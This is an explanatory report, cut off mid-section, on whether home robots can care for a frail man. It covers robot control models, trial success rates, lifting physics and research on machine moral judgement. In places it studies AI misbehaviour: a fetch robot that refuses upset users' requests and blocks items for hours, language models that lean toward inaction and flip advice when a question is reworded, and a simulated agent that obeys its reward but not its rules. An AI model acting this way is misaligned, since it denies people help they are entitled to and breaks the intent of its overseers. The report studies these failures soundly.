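The request affects which step the system chooses, but the movement depends only on that step and the images (which here include the joint positions). Suppose the man said, "Clear the table, but go slowly, I'm dizzy." If the chosen step is "pick up the glass", the part of the system that moves the arm never receives his warning. The company's 2026 model, π0.7, also passes on the original request, so a warning could affect the movement.

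π0.5 also has no separate software for detecting collisions or planning a path around obstacles. Whether the arm misses the man's elbow depends on what the network learned in training.

The robot can correct some mistakes because it keeps taking new images. If the plate slips, the next images show it on the table and the model can output "pick up the plate" again. But Black and colleagues describe robots that opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, struggled with unfamiliar handles, or blocked the camera's view of a spill with their arm. The company suggested that future robots could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Until they do, a person has to notice that the robot is stuck and either talk it through the job or take over by teleoperation.

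*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) adds two main things to this design. The model receives up to six past images from each camera, taken a second apart, which give it a few seconds of memory. A separate image generator also produces a picture of how the scene should look soon, for example with the fridge door open and the gripper on its handle. This shows the model how to hold the handle, which the words "open the fridge" don't specify. For longer jobs, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system in March 2026 that allows tasks of more than ten minutes. A care robot would need a much longer memory, including a record of whether the man also refused his tablets yesterday.

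The robot's reaction time matters too. On most of its robots, π0.7 carries out 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of movement before starting a new prediction, and the team trained it to handle computing delays of up to 0.24 seconds. In the worst case, about three-quarters of a second could pass between the man losing his balance and any change in the arm's movement. A person can react to something they see in roughly a quarter of a second.

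Other companies arrange the stages differently. 1X (2026) announced in January that its humanoid, NEO, generates a video of its next action and uses a second model to turn the video into movements. General-purpose AI models may also become better planners. When Black and colleagues tested different planners for choosing their robot's steps, GPT-4 did worst, while π0.5 did slightly better than a human expert. But GPT-4 is now an old model. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, even though it was not designed for the physical world. However, a robot has much less time for computation when catching a falling man than when painting.

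### Results in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in three real homes that were not in its training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many tasks took two to five minutes, and the team averaged results over ten trials per task in each home. Black and colleagues report consistent success, but their score is roughly the percentage of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes would get about 50%.

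The web page published with Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* paper (2025) reports success rates of 83% for full cleaning tasks and 94% for the simpler job of putting named objects of unfamiliar kinds into a drawer. Both figures are averages over parts of a task. A robot with an 83% chance of dealing correctly with each of ten dishes would clear the whole table only about 16% of the time, assuming that failures were independent and it never retried. Moving eight of the ten dishes would still save someone some work.

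The team trained versions of the model on data from between 3 and 104 locations, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Most encouragingly, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms themselves. The robot still made mistakes on short tidying tasks, but about as many as it would have made in a room it had trained in.

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review published in July, calls the home tests notable but points out that the company chose the conditions and that nobody has independently reproduced the results.

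The company's later model in *π*0.6* (2025) got better at making espresso, assembling boxes and folding 11 types of laundry by learning from its own attempts. π0.7, a single general model, then matched the versions specialised for these jobs. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Across 14 scenarios of three to six instructions each, it followed instructions much better than the earlier models.

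Ai and colleagues also tested whether the robot would follow instructions that reversed what it had learned. In training, robots had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the researchers asked for the opposite. Earlier models struggled, because a model trained on only one way of handling a scene tends to repeat it whatever the instruction. π0.7 did much better. This ability would be useful to a man who wants his glass left on the table when everyone else's is cleared away. However, the test measures obedience rather than judgement, and a robot with good judgement might ask the reason for an odd request before carrying it out.

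π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. The rate falls to between 60% and 80% for new tasks, or for familiar tasks on a robot that has never done them. In one such test, the model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, though all its folding data came from smaller robots. Ten experienced human operators succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried this task with the same arms by remote control. The model's result is impressive, but the operators' result suggests that unfamiliar arms are awkward for anybody, and a person folding the shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

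Longer new tasks are harder for π0.7. The team says that simply asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, so a person had to coach it through the steps with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers could then use the coaching sessions to train a planner that did about as well without the coach. They also admit that with so much training data they can't be certain which tasks are new to the model, so some of the "unseen" results may overstate how well it handles new tasks.

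Figure's test used more homes and a stricter score. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company took its humanoid to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without collecting any data in them beforehand. The robot had to put toys and other objects scattered around a living room into a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robot succeeded in 56% of trials using Figure's new model, Helix 2.5.

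Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for another model in the same experiment. Helix 2.5 had first trained on a large dataset of human behaviour and the other model had not, so the gap doesn't measure progress over time. Figure also used a fixed version of the system for each task, so the test doesn't clearly show that one model can switch between all three tasks. The results are the company's own and have had no independent peer review.

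A robot that tried these three jobs every morning, with an independent 56% chance of finishing each, would finish all three on about 18% of days. Figure's robot failed to complete 44% of its trials, while the Manifold question described earlier allows a person to correct errors in no more than 5% of chores. The 56% can't be compared directly with π0.5's 83%, because a robot that put away nine toys out of ten would score about 90% on Physical Intelligence's measure and zero on Figure's.

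Promotional videos are weaker evidence than either test. Hindustan Times reports a problem that Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chip company Nvidia, calls the "blind gymnast". Robots can practise a routine millions of times in simulation and perform it very well, but fail when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. A backflip is therefore little evidence that a robot can put away toys. Videos can also make robots look faster than they are. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced the opening of the company's latest models to outside developers on 13 October, includes a clip of a customer's robot in Utah played at twice its real speed. Those developers adapt the model to their own task by uploading data from their own robots, so even the newest models generally still need some preparation for a new job.

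### What a household can buy or hire

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the home humanoid closest to reaching ordinary buyers. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) says it sold its entire first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch in October 2025. The deposit was only $200, so the orders show curiosity more than confidence that the robot will be useful. Full production began in Hayward, California, in April 2026, but the first robots went to the company's own laboratory and home tests.

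In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that 1X's NEO robot was due in US homes at the end of the year. It would not be fully autonomous at first, and operators would control it remotely. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described it as available for pre-order.

1X does not appear to have published the share of chores that NEO completes without an operator, which is the number a buyer most needs. The company said in January that NEO could act autonomously on any request, even with unfamiliar tasks and objects, and its videos showed the robot packing a lunch box, ironing a shirt and operating a toilet seat. But a video of one success doesn't show how often the robot fails, and NEO would not need operators at launch if it could reliably do whatever its owner asked.

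The Wall Street Journal also tested NEO, which could load a dishwasher but failed to crack a walnut, according to Dr. Web's *1X NEO Humanoid* (2026). Dr. Web doesn't mention whether an operator was controlling the robot. If one was, the test shows that NEO's body can load a dishwasher, but not that its software can. In *Home robots can already walk*, Vargas (2026) calls NEO's new hands impressive because they have touch sensors and can control their force, but he thinks the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

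Remote control also changes who makes the moral decisions. If an operator were controlling the robot when the man refused his tablets, a stranger would see him close to tears, hear him ask for a secret to be kept, and decide what to do about his daughter. That might be better than leaving the decision to the robot. But his carer would then be a person watching through a camera and working slowly through the robot's hands, and he might not realise that she was there.

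Some companies sell robot cleaning instead of robots. In May 2026, the San Francisco start-up Gatsby sent a humanoid to clean a customer's home, Fast Company reported. Gatsby charges $150 a session. The robot wipes surfaces and does the floors by itself, and a person takes over remotely for harder jobs. Another company, Tau Robotics, brings a humanoid to people's homes for $60 an hour, partly to collect training data. These robots work in real homes, but only for a few hours per visit, and they don't have to deal with whatever happens at night.

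In China, GigaAI planned to put 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots in employees' homes at the end of May 2026. The S1 has two arms and a wheeled base, and in demonstrations it fried eggs, chopped vegetables, hung up laundry and made a bed. GigaAI wants to lend robots to households in Wuhan for free in the first half of 2027, then sell them for about $15,000. Testing with employees is a sensible way to find faults, but it is weak evidence of how well the robot would work in other people's homes. Employees know how the robot works, are more likely to forgive its mistakes, and may not want to criticize it to their employer.

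Figure does not sell its robot to households. Tesla's Optimus started much of the current interest in humanoids, but the Metaculus forecasters quoted earlier didn't expect US consumers to be able to buy one until 2029.

Most humanoids do no housework. Hindustan Times cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that over 60% of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 were used for shows, training-data collection or research. The newspaper also points out that making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the same task hundreds of times a day for years. For example, wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, and the manufacturer Reflex wants those in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A test lasting a few minutes in each of 30 homes can't show how often a robot will break down in its second year.

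Mark Rolston, who has designed a humanoid for the US company Apptronik, told Fast Company that some humanoids might enter homes in 2026 but wouldn't get anything done there. The Figure results suggest that this is too harsh, since a robot that sometimes makes the bed is doing some useful work. He was more accurate in saying that owners would mostly be paying for the pleasure of showing the robot off.

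### Lifting, washing and toileting

A frail person who can't get out of bed alone needs lifting, washing and help using the toilet, as well as housework. Brooks noted in his 2026 review that nobody had demonstrated a robot reliably doing even one of these personal care tasks. A company video shows NEO brushing a person's hair, which is also personal care but takes little force. OneRobotics, a Chinese company, is sending robots into elder care facilities, but the tasks Fast Company lists are chores such as tidying kitchens and bathrooms.

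Strength is one obstacle. Mchunu repeats 1X's figures for NEO, which weighs about 30 kg, has an arm payload of about 8 kg, and can carry about 25 kg and lift up to 70 kg. Each leg of a 70 kg man weighs roughly 11 or 12 kg, so if the 8 kg limit applies to each arm separately, NEO couldn't hold up his leg with one arm while washing it with the other.

The 70 kg figure doesn't mean that NEO could lift the man out of his chair, either. A weight is much easier to lift close to the body, but a seated person is some way in front of the helper. Suppose a 30 kg robot takes half his weight, 35 kg, with its hands 40 cm in front of its ankles. If the robot's own weight is directly above its ankles, the combined centre of gravity is 35 × 40 ÷ (35 + 30), or about 22 cm, in front of the ankles. If its toes reach only 15 cm past its ankles, it will topple onto him.

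The robot could lean back by about 14 cm to compensate, but if he then stood up by himself or let go, it would fall over backwards. A 60 kg robot in the same position would have its combined centre of gravity just under 15 cm forward, so it could barely stay upright without leaning. But if it fell, it would hit him with about twice the energy. These numbers are only illustrative, and a real robot could take a step or have a wide wheeled base, but they show why stronger motors alone can't solve the problem for a light robot.

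A robot strong enough for hard physical work probably puts people nearby at risk, according to Hindustan Times. One that can support 35 kg can also press that hard on someone's ribs if it misjudges where they are. 1X tries to make NEO gentler with a soft body and with motors that pull on cables, like tendons, so that its limbs give way when something pushes back. This should make a bump less harmful, but a 30 kg robot falling on a frail person could still break a bone. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, another maker of humanoids, expects the industry to keep early models in regulated workplaces such as warehouses until safety standards improve.

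Stopping on contact won't work for robots that wash or lift people either. GigaAI says that sensors in the SeeLight S1 freeze its movements as soon as it touches a child or a pet. This suits a robot carrying laundry, but a robot that washes people has to touch them for minutes at a time. If something goes wrong while a robot is holding someone halfway out of a chair, freezing and letting go might both be dangerous. The robot would need to lower the person gently, even if they struggled.

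Washing someone also requires a good sense of touch. According to Hindustan Times, the best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity. That may be compatible with Brooks's pessimistic forecast, which concerned robots in actual use. But the roboticist Ludovic Righetti says robot hands are less sensitive than human ones. People can find a grain of sand by touch and notice small differences in temperature. A carer uses the same abilities to tell that the water is too hot or that a patch of skin is about to tear.

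The training methods that worked for laundry are hard to apply to lifting patients. Physical Intelligence improved its models partly by letting robots attempt tasks and then training on the results, including the failures. Nobody would let a robot learn to lift patients this way, because a failure could injure someone. Developers could practise with weighted dummies, simulations and healthy volunteers, but none of these will behave quite like a confused person who is frightened of falling.

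Helping someone use the toilet combines all these difficulties. The robot has to help the person stand, undress them, lower them onto the seat, clean them and get them dressed again, in a small room with a hard floor. When a robot gets stuck, a remote operator usually looks through its cameras and takes over, but this is least welcome in the bathroom.

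## Can present AI systems make sound moral decisions?

Present AI systems can often make sound moral decisions in writing. In one experiment, people rated moral advice from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, slightly above that of a professional ethicist. But models of the same generation could reverse their advice when researchers merely reworded the question. Many tests also use a short written dilemma, in which somebody has already spotted the moral problem and removed everything irrelevant. A home robot would have to spot the problem itself and then physically carry out its decision.

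Engineers can write principles for a machine to follow, train it on people's judgements, or combine the two so that it learns principles people can still read and correct.

### Principles written in advance

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's stories. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second Law requires it to obey people unless that would break the First. If missing the heart tablets would harm the man in the armchair, a robot that followed these laws would have to override his refusal, because the laws rank his orders below his health and give no weight to his right to choose.

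Around 2010, Susan and Michael Anderson programmed NAO, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics, with a principle for balancing the duties to respect a patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. NAO could bring patients their medicine, talk to them and e-mail an overseer, typically a doctor. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons wrote that, as far as they knew, NAO was the first robot to use an ethical principle to choose its actions.

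The doctor tells the robot when the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long the patient has before losing that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and the results change as time passes. It then decides whether to challenge a refusal by much the same rule as the Andersons' program for refused treatments.

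Suppose the man's tablets are due at eight, and missing them would cause harm that rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 12 hours (these numbers are invented). When he pushes the tray away at eight, the harm is still zero, so the robot can accept his refusal. By eleven the harm is 0.5, and at some point reminding him becomes better than leaving him alone. The robot e-mails the doctor only when the man could be harmed or lose a considerable benefit.

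This is a considerate way to handle a simple refusal, and anyone can check how the robot reached its decision. But the man has said the tablets make him dizzy. If he is right, another dose might hurt him, and the doctor's figures need changing, which the robot can't do. The method also assumes that the patient is a competent adult.

The Andersons accept limits like these and think a machine should not decide by itself when ethicists disagree about what is permissible. However, a robot alone with someone at night may have nobody to pass the decision to. Passing it on can also remove the choice, since asking the daughter whether to keep the secret would reveal it to her.

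*Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design for a home robot that considers users' emotions when deciding whether to fetch what they ask for. The robot follows a behaviour tree, a flowchart of checks in a fixed order. One check places the user's emotion on a grid that runs from negative to positive and from calm to agitated. If the user is extremely angry, the robot will usually refuse to bring anything dangerous or mind-altering, including medicines that people can overdose on. If the user is extremely sad, it makes extra checks first because of the risk of suicide.

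If the man, still in tears, asked for the whole bottle of tablets at ten o'clock, these checks might catch a danger that a robot watching only for missed doses would overlook. But the design errs on the side of refusing, on the grounds that the average user can get up and fetch the object. This man can barely stand, so if the robot refuses him something, he may go without it or fall on the way to the kitchen. The team suggested ways to test the design but reported no test.

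### Judgements learned from people

Engineers can also train a machine on moral judgements people have already made. The Scientific American article describes two early proposals. In 2005, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki of Hokkaido University suggested searching the web for what people had considered acceptable and using statistics to answer new questions. A year later, Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor suggested training neural networks on example cases. Researchers later built Delphi, a model trained specifically to answer moral questions.

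Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn moral judgement from vast amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further on people's feedback about their answers. A model can work from a plain description of the man's evening without anybody scoring his dizziness. It could suggest phoning the pharmacist even though no programmer wrote a rule about pharmacists. But nobody can look up the principle behind its answer, as they could with NAO.

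In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people to rate advice from GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", Appiah's New York Times column. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The two did not differ significantly on nuance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In another part of the research, people preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants by a small margin.

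These results show that the advice persuades readers, but not that it is right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution because the column's dilemmas are so difficult. Style may also explain part of the effect, an objection that *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises to the study by Aharoni and colleagues, in which people compared ten pairs of answers by GPT-4 and university students. People would find it harder to notice a robot's poor decisions if it explained them well.

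Training on human opinion also works less well where opinion is split. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models' judgments matched people's when people largely agreed with each other, but in divisive cases they missed much of the variety in human views and drew on a narrower set of values. A prompt that encouraged the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. Most people would probably oppose forcing the tablets on the man, but they might well disagree about his secret, so a model would represent their views least well there.

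### The same dilemma in different words

A morally rational agent treats like cases alike, so rewording a question should not change the agent's answer. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this in four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. They first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) and to 285 people from a representative US sample.

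In the moral dilemmas, the models leaned more strongly towards inaction than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation. In the cooperation problems, they gave more altruistic answers than people did.

The second experiment compared the models with 474 new participants on dilemmas that the team had reworded without changing their logic. The models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. In the third experiment, which used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", such as whether to help a roommate, the models showed the same two biases but people did not.

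Such a bias could determine whether the robot reveals the man's secret. If the robot's software prompts a model with "Should I tell his daughter?", a bias towards "no" would lead the robot to keep the secret. If the prompt is "Should I keep this from his daughter?", the same answer would lead it to tell her. Nobody in the house would see the prompt or know that its wording had made the difference. The bias towards doing nothing could also be dangerous when the man is struggling to get out of his chair.

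In the last experiment, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a helpful chatbot had both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier thinks the biases came from training the model to behave the way the company and its users thought a chatbot should. If so, people's ratings are a poor way to detect the biases, and the high ratings in Dillion's study don't rule out serious inconsistency.

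Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views do not hold, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the answers.

Models may also treat people unfairly. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials on nine models, varying protected attributes of the people in four dilemmas. All nine models showed significant biases, though they did not all favour the same groups. A home robot with such a bias might accept one person's refusal but argue with another's.

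Cheung's team tested models from 2024. Companies have since released much more capable models, which may be more consistent, but greater general ability doesn't guarantee it, since chatbot training appears to have introduced the inconsistency. A newer study, described in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), found that models also tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. A robot that made the same error could misjudge how much a family expects a daughter to know about her father's health.

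### Competence or imitation

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them for the right reasons. The distinction comes from a 2026 *Nature* paper by Haas and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, they argue that existing tests can't prove competence. They think such proof would be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for example if hospitals used it to help allocate organs for transplant.

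*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three problems that the team identified. One is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may be reasoning about a case or reproducing something similar from its training data, and its answer alone may not show which. Patients who refuse treatment are a standard example in medical ethics, so a language model's training data probably includes hundreds of them. A tester could change a detail that ought to change the answer, for example by saying that the tablets are vitamins or that the man already took a double dose that morning. If the model still gave the usual answer about balancing autonomy against harm, it would be repeating its training data rather than reasoning about the case.

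Another problem is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, including some that are not themselves moral. Whether missing one dose is dangerous is a medical fact, but it could determine whether the robot should break the man's confidence. To show competence, a model has to respond to changes in that danger and ignore changes in irrelevant details, such as the colour of the tray.

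The team also points out that one model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. It might keep the man's secret on Monday because promises should be kept, then phone his daughter on Tuesday because his health matters more. A human judge might accept either decision on its own, but the man would reasonably feel that he could not rely on the robot.

Researchers disagree about what to measure a model against. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* says that existing tests define moral competence differently and therefore reach different conclusions about what models can do. Some researchers compare a model's reasoning with that of ethicists. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* instead proposes checking whether a model's judgements have the structure that competence requires, without using humans as the standard. Testers would then not have to choose between two good carers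 who disagree. But a robot could have coherent judgements and still have terrible values, so a structural test could rule out incompetent robots but couldn't show that the rest are safe to have at home.

### Reasons that a machine can rank

A hybrid system might avoid some of this inconsistency by learning explicit rules from correction. Dargasz (2025) built a simple version for a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The system combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards by trial and error, with the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons.

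Her agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it bumps into someone on the bridge, it may push them into the river, and people sometimes fall in by themselves. Anyone in the water will drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent learns two default rules, which are rules that hold unless a stronger reason defeats them:

person on the bridge → do not push anyone off

person in the water → rescue them

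A rule binds the agent if the rule's condition is true and it doesn't contradict the other rules the agent has accepted or a higher-ranking rule that also applies. If the quickest way to a drowning person is through the person on the bridge, the agent works out that its next step can't satisfy both the rule to reach the drowning person quickly and the rule to avoid hitting the person on the bridge. If it hasn't ranked the two rules, it can accept either one but not both, so it picks one at random.

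A "moral judge", either a person or a program, then corrects the agent. The judge names the duty the agent neglected and the fact that created that duty. The agent adds the rule if it didn't already have it, and ranks it above the rules it had followed. In Dargasz's main experiment, the judge taught the agent to put rescue first.

The same method can represent part of the medicine case:

secret requested → do not tell the daughter

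dose missed → tell the daughter

The man has asked for secrecy and missed a dose, so the robot's two rules conflict. Neither rule outranks the other yet, so the robot chooses at random. Suppose it keeps the secret. If the daughter is the judge, she replies that the robot should have told her because he missed a dose. The rule about missed doses now outranks the rule about secrecy, so the robot tells her the next time both apply.

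This makes the robot consistent, but perhaps too rigid. It will now report every missed dose, even a harmless one, until somebody teaches it a finer rule, such as one about doses that are dangerous to miss. Horty's logic allows rankings that depend on the circumstances, but Dargasz's agent learns a single ranking. That ranking also depends on who the judge is, since the man would teach the robot the opposite one.

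The system also distinguishes duties that forbid actions from duties that set a goal. It enforces prohibitions with a filter, called a shield, that removes the forbidden actions while the agent carries on with its work. When a duty sets a goal, a separately trained network takes control until the agent achieves it. If the robot also had a rule to steady the man when he is unsafe on his feet, it would treat that rule as conflicting with phoning his daughter, because both are goals and they need different first movements. Without a ranking, it might go to the phone while he fell. If it had learned to rank safety first, it would help him back into his chair and then phone.

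Dargasz tested her agent in a simulated world made of square tiles. It delivered the package in all 1,000 runs. Somebody ended up in the water in 631 runs, and the agent always rescued them. In 44 runs, the duty to rescue people conflicted with the duty not to push them off the bridge, and each time the agent pushed somebody off, as its ranking of the duties allowed.

She also trained a rival agent that had no moral rules, only a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. Over 1,000 runs it made every delivery, completed a rescue in all 874 runs in which somebody was in the water, and pushed nobody. It had learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move, which still left time for the rescue. It had also learned where people would fall in, and waited there.

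The rival system got better results and behaved more like a sensible person on the bridge. But it had learned the patterns of one small world, including exactly where the next accident would happen, and a home is less predictable. Dargasz argues that explicit reasons should work better in new situations with the same moral facts, and people can inspect them. That is a good argument for readable rules, but her result shows that strictly ranking duties can cause harm that a brief pause would have avoided. Her system may need to estimate consequences too.

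In another of Dargasz's tests, a motionless person blocked one of two bridges. The agent had learned to deliver packages without the shield, and the blocked bridge was its shortest route. When she switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter that bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. After she retrained it with the shield on, it took the other bridge and delivered every package without pushing anyone. This supports Scheutz's view that engineers can't simply add moral rules to a finished robot. If a company trained a robot to deliver tablets and only later forbade it to force them on anyone, the robot might keep offering them to the man for hours.

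### Noticing the problem

The simulation notifies Dargasz's agent whenever somebody is on the bridge or in the water, but a home robot would get no such notifications. Its cameras and microphones might record an hour of television, a cat on the windowsill, a long complaint about the neighbours, and the man quietly asking it not to tell his daughter. The robot would have to recognise that this request matters more than the rest.

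Most written tests don't check whether a model can identify morally relevant features for itself. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticise researchers for relying on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already pointed out, and for checking a model's verdict more than its reasoning. They propose scoring five abilities: identifying the relevant features, judging their importance, explaining what reasons those features give, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. In a later paper, *Beyond Verdicts*, three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argue for testing models on unfiltered information.

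In the armchair case, the missing information is what the tablets are for and how risky it is to skip one. A competent model would recognize that it needs to find out, but Scheutz points out that finding out can also be a moral decision for a robot. If the robot rings the daughter to ask about the tablets, she will probably guess that her father hasn't taken them.

It is hard to test at scale whether a model notices moral features, because somebody has to decide what it should have noticed. Researchers often use another language model to mark the answers, but that model may miss the same features. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by changing details that should not matter morally and checking whether the model still picks out the same features. Its test cases cover different kinds of moral concern in social settings that range from close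 relationships to distant ones. If a model noticed the man's request for secrecy when he whispered it over tea but missed it when he whispered it over soup, testers would know something was wrong without having to agree on whether the robot should keep the secret. But a model that missed the request both times would pass, so researchers also need tests with known answers.

### Acting on the answer

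A robot can reason as its teachers intended and still act differently. Dargasz's moral judge required the agent to stay off the bridge whenever somebody was on it. The agent learned the corresponding duty but went onto the bridge anyway and just avoided collisions, because its training penalised it only for pushing people. It was also supposed to save whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person instead.

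The same could happen in home robots such as those running π0.5, which choose a step in words before generating the movement. A language model might decide that the robot should respect the man's refusal, but this would have no effect if the part that moves the arm has learned only to put tablets into people's hands.

Researchers have started to test the judgement of models that might control robots. They are testing for semantic safety, which requires a robot to understand what objects and instructions mean as well as avoid collisions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of these tests. The researchers also gave the models a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Constitutions generated from data produced the best result, 84.3% alignment with the benchmark, and did better than human-written constitutions or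 no constitution.

This approach also combines principles with learning, and people can read and edit the rules. The researchers don't propose one constitution for every robot, because laws and cultures differ. But a score of 84.3% means about one answer in six is wrong. If a robot faced four such questions in a day and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about half the time. An ordinary day might be easier, because researchers choose benchmark questions to test for problems, but frail people and medicines might make it harder.

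The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, uses text, images and video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes an image section of 164 pairs, each with a picture and a restriction on the robot, such as the most its arm can carry or a need to keep things sterile. The model has to work out from the picture which objects would violate the restriction. In the video section, it has to decide whether the person on screen faces a realistic risk of injury. This is much closer to watching the man get up from his chair than a written description is. But the model is told to look for an injury, and a test of physical danger does not cover secrets or unfair decisions.

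*HazardArena* (2026) tests vision-language-action models on safe and unsafe versions of a task that share the same layout and movements. For example, one version might be pouring water into a glass and the other pouring it over a plugged-in toaster. If a robot completes only the safe version, the reason can't be that the unsafe one was physically harder.

The researchers found that extra training on safe tasks alone can make a model better at handling objects without teaching it which tasks to avoid. The model then also gets better at dangerous versions of those tasks, an effect they call hazard amplification. This is a serious problem for home robots, because companies mostly train them to complete useful chores.

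The researchers examined two ways to reduce the problem. One adds a separate vision-language model to check for danger while the robot works. The other trains the robot on demonstrations of refusing unsafe tasks. A separate checker could draw on a language model's broad knowledge, but it would also have that model's inconsistencies and might take too long when somebody is falling. A robot trained to refuse might respond faster. But in the armchair example, refusing to act can be the wrong decision, so the robot would also need to learn when to step in.

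### What researchers have demonstrated

Present AI systems are further along in weighing reasons than in any other part of morally rational decision-making. The NAO robot has done this, though only for medicine reminders and with figures from a doctor. Language models can weigh a wider range of reasons, but mainly in text. Dargasz's agent applied its priorities consistently in a world of tiles where it was given the moral facts. The language models in Cheung's experiments faced much richer situations and were less consistent.

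AI systems are further behind at noticing moral problems. When asked, models can answer most of the questions about safe robot behaviour in the first ASIMOV benchmark, but tests of whether they reliably pick out moral features are still new. None of these experiments put a robot in a real home and required it to notice a moral problem unprompted, weigh the reasons and act on its own judgement. A good score in any of them is therefore weak evidence that a robot would handle the refused tablets well.

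## Which emotional abilities does a home robot need, and can a machine without feelings be moral?

A home robot needs to recognise people's feelings, express a suitable response, and let those feelings affect what it does. Language models already do well on written tests of these abilities. In one study, they averaged 81% on emotional-intelligence tests on which people had averaged 56%. The evidence from robots is older and much weaker. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine must have feelings to be moral.

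### Four emotional abilities

When the man in the armchair pushes his pills away, the robot first has to recognise that he is upset and ideally understand why. The clues are his voice, his wet eyes, and what he says now and said last week.

A robot expresses emotion through its wording, tone and movement. "I'm sorry they make you dizzy" would sound insincere if the arm kept clearing the tray at the same speed. A good response might calm him enough to sit down again, but it might also mislead him about what he is talking to.

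Emotion also has to guide the robot's actions. A robot could correctly label the man as sad and speak to him kindly, then keep repeating its reminder every ten minutes. The design by Tuttösí and colleagues, in which a robot checks the user's mood before fetching things, is meant to avoid this. It uses the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea of somatic markers, feelings that people attach to things and choices and that guide their decisions before they reason. Designers tag knives as dangerous, for example, and some medicines as "mind-altering", so the robot doesn't have to work through every possible consequence of every request.

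The robot then stays on alert for 30 minutes after someone asks for a dangerous object and for four hours after a request for a mind-altering one. If it refuses such a request, the period restarts. If the man's heart tablets were tagged as mind-altering, the robot would bring him nothing from its "vehicle" category for four hours, presumably including the car keys. This crude substitute for caution works without the robot feeling anything.

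A robot with feelings would actually worry about him. He might value that for its own sake, as people value being loved as well as being looked after. Its feelings would also complicate the household, because people could mistreat a robot that can suffer.

### Understanding feelings on paper

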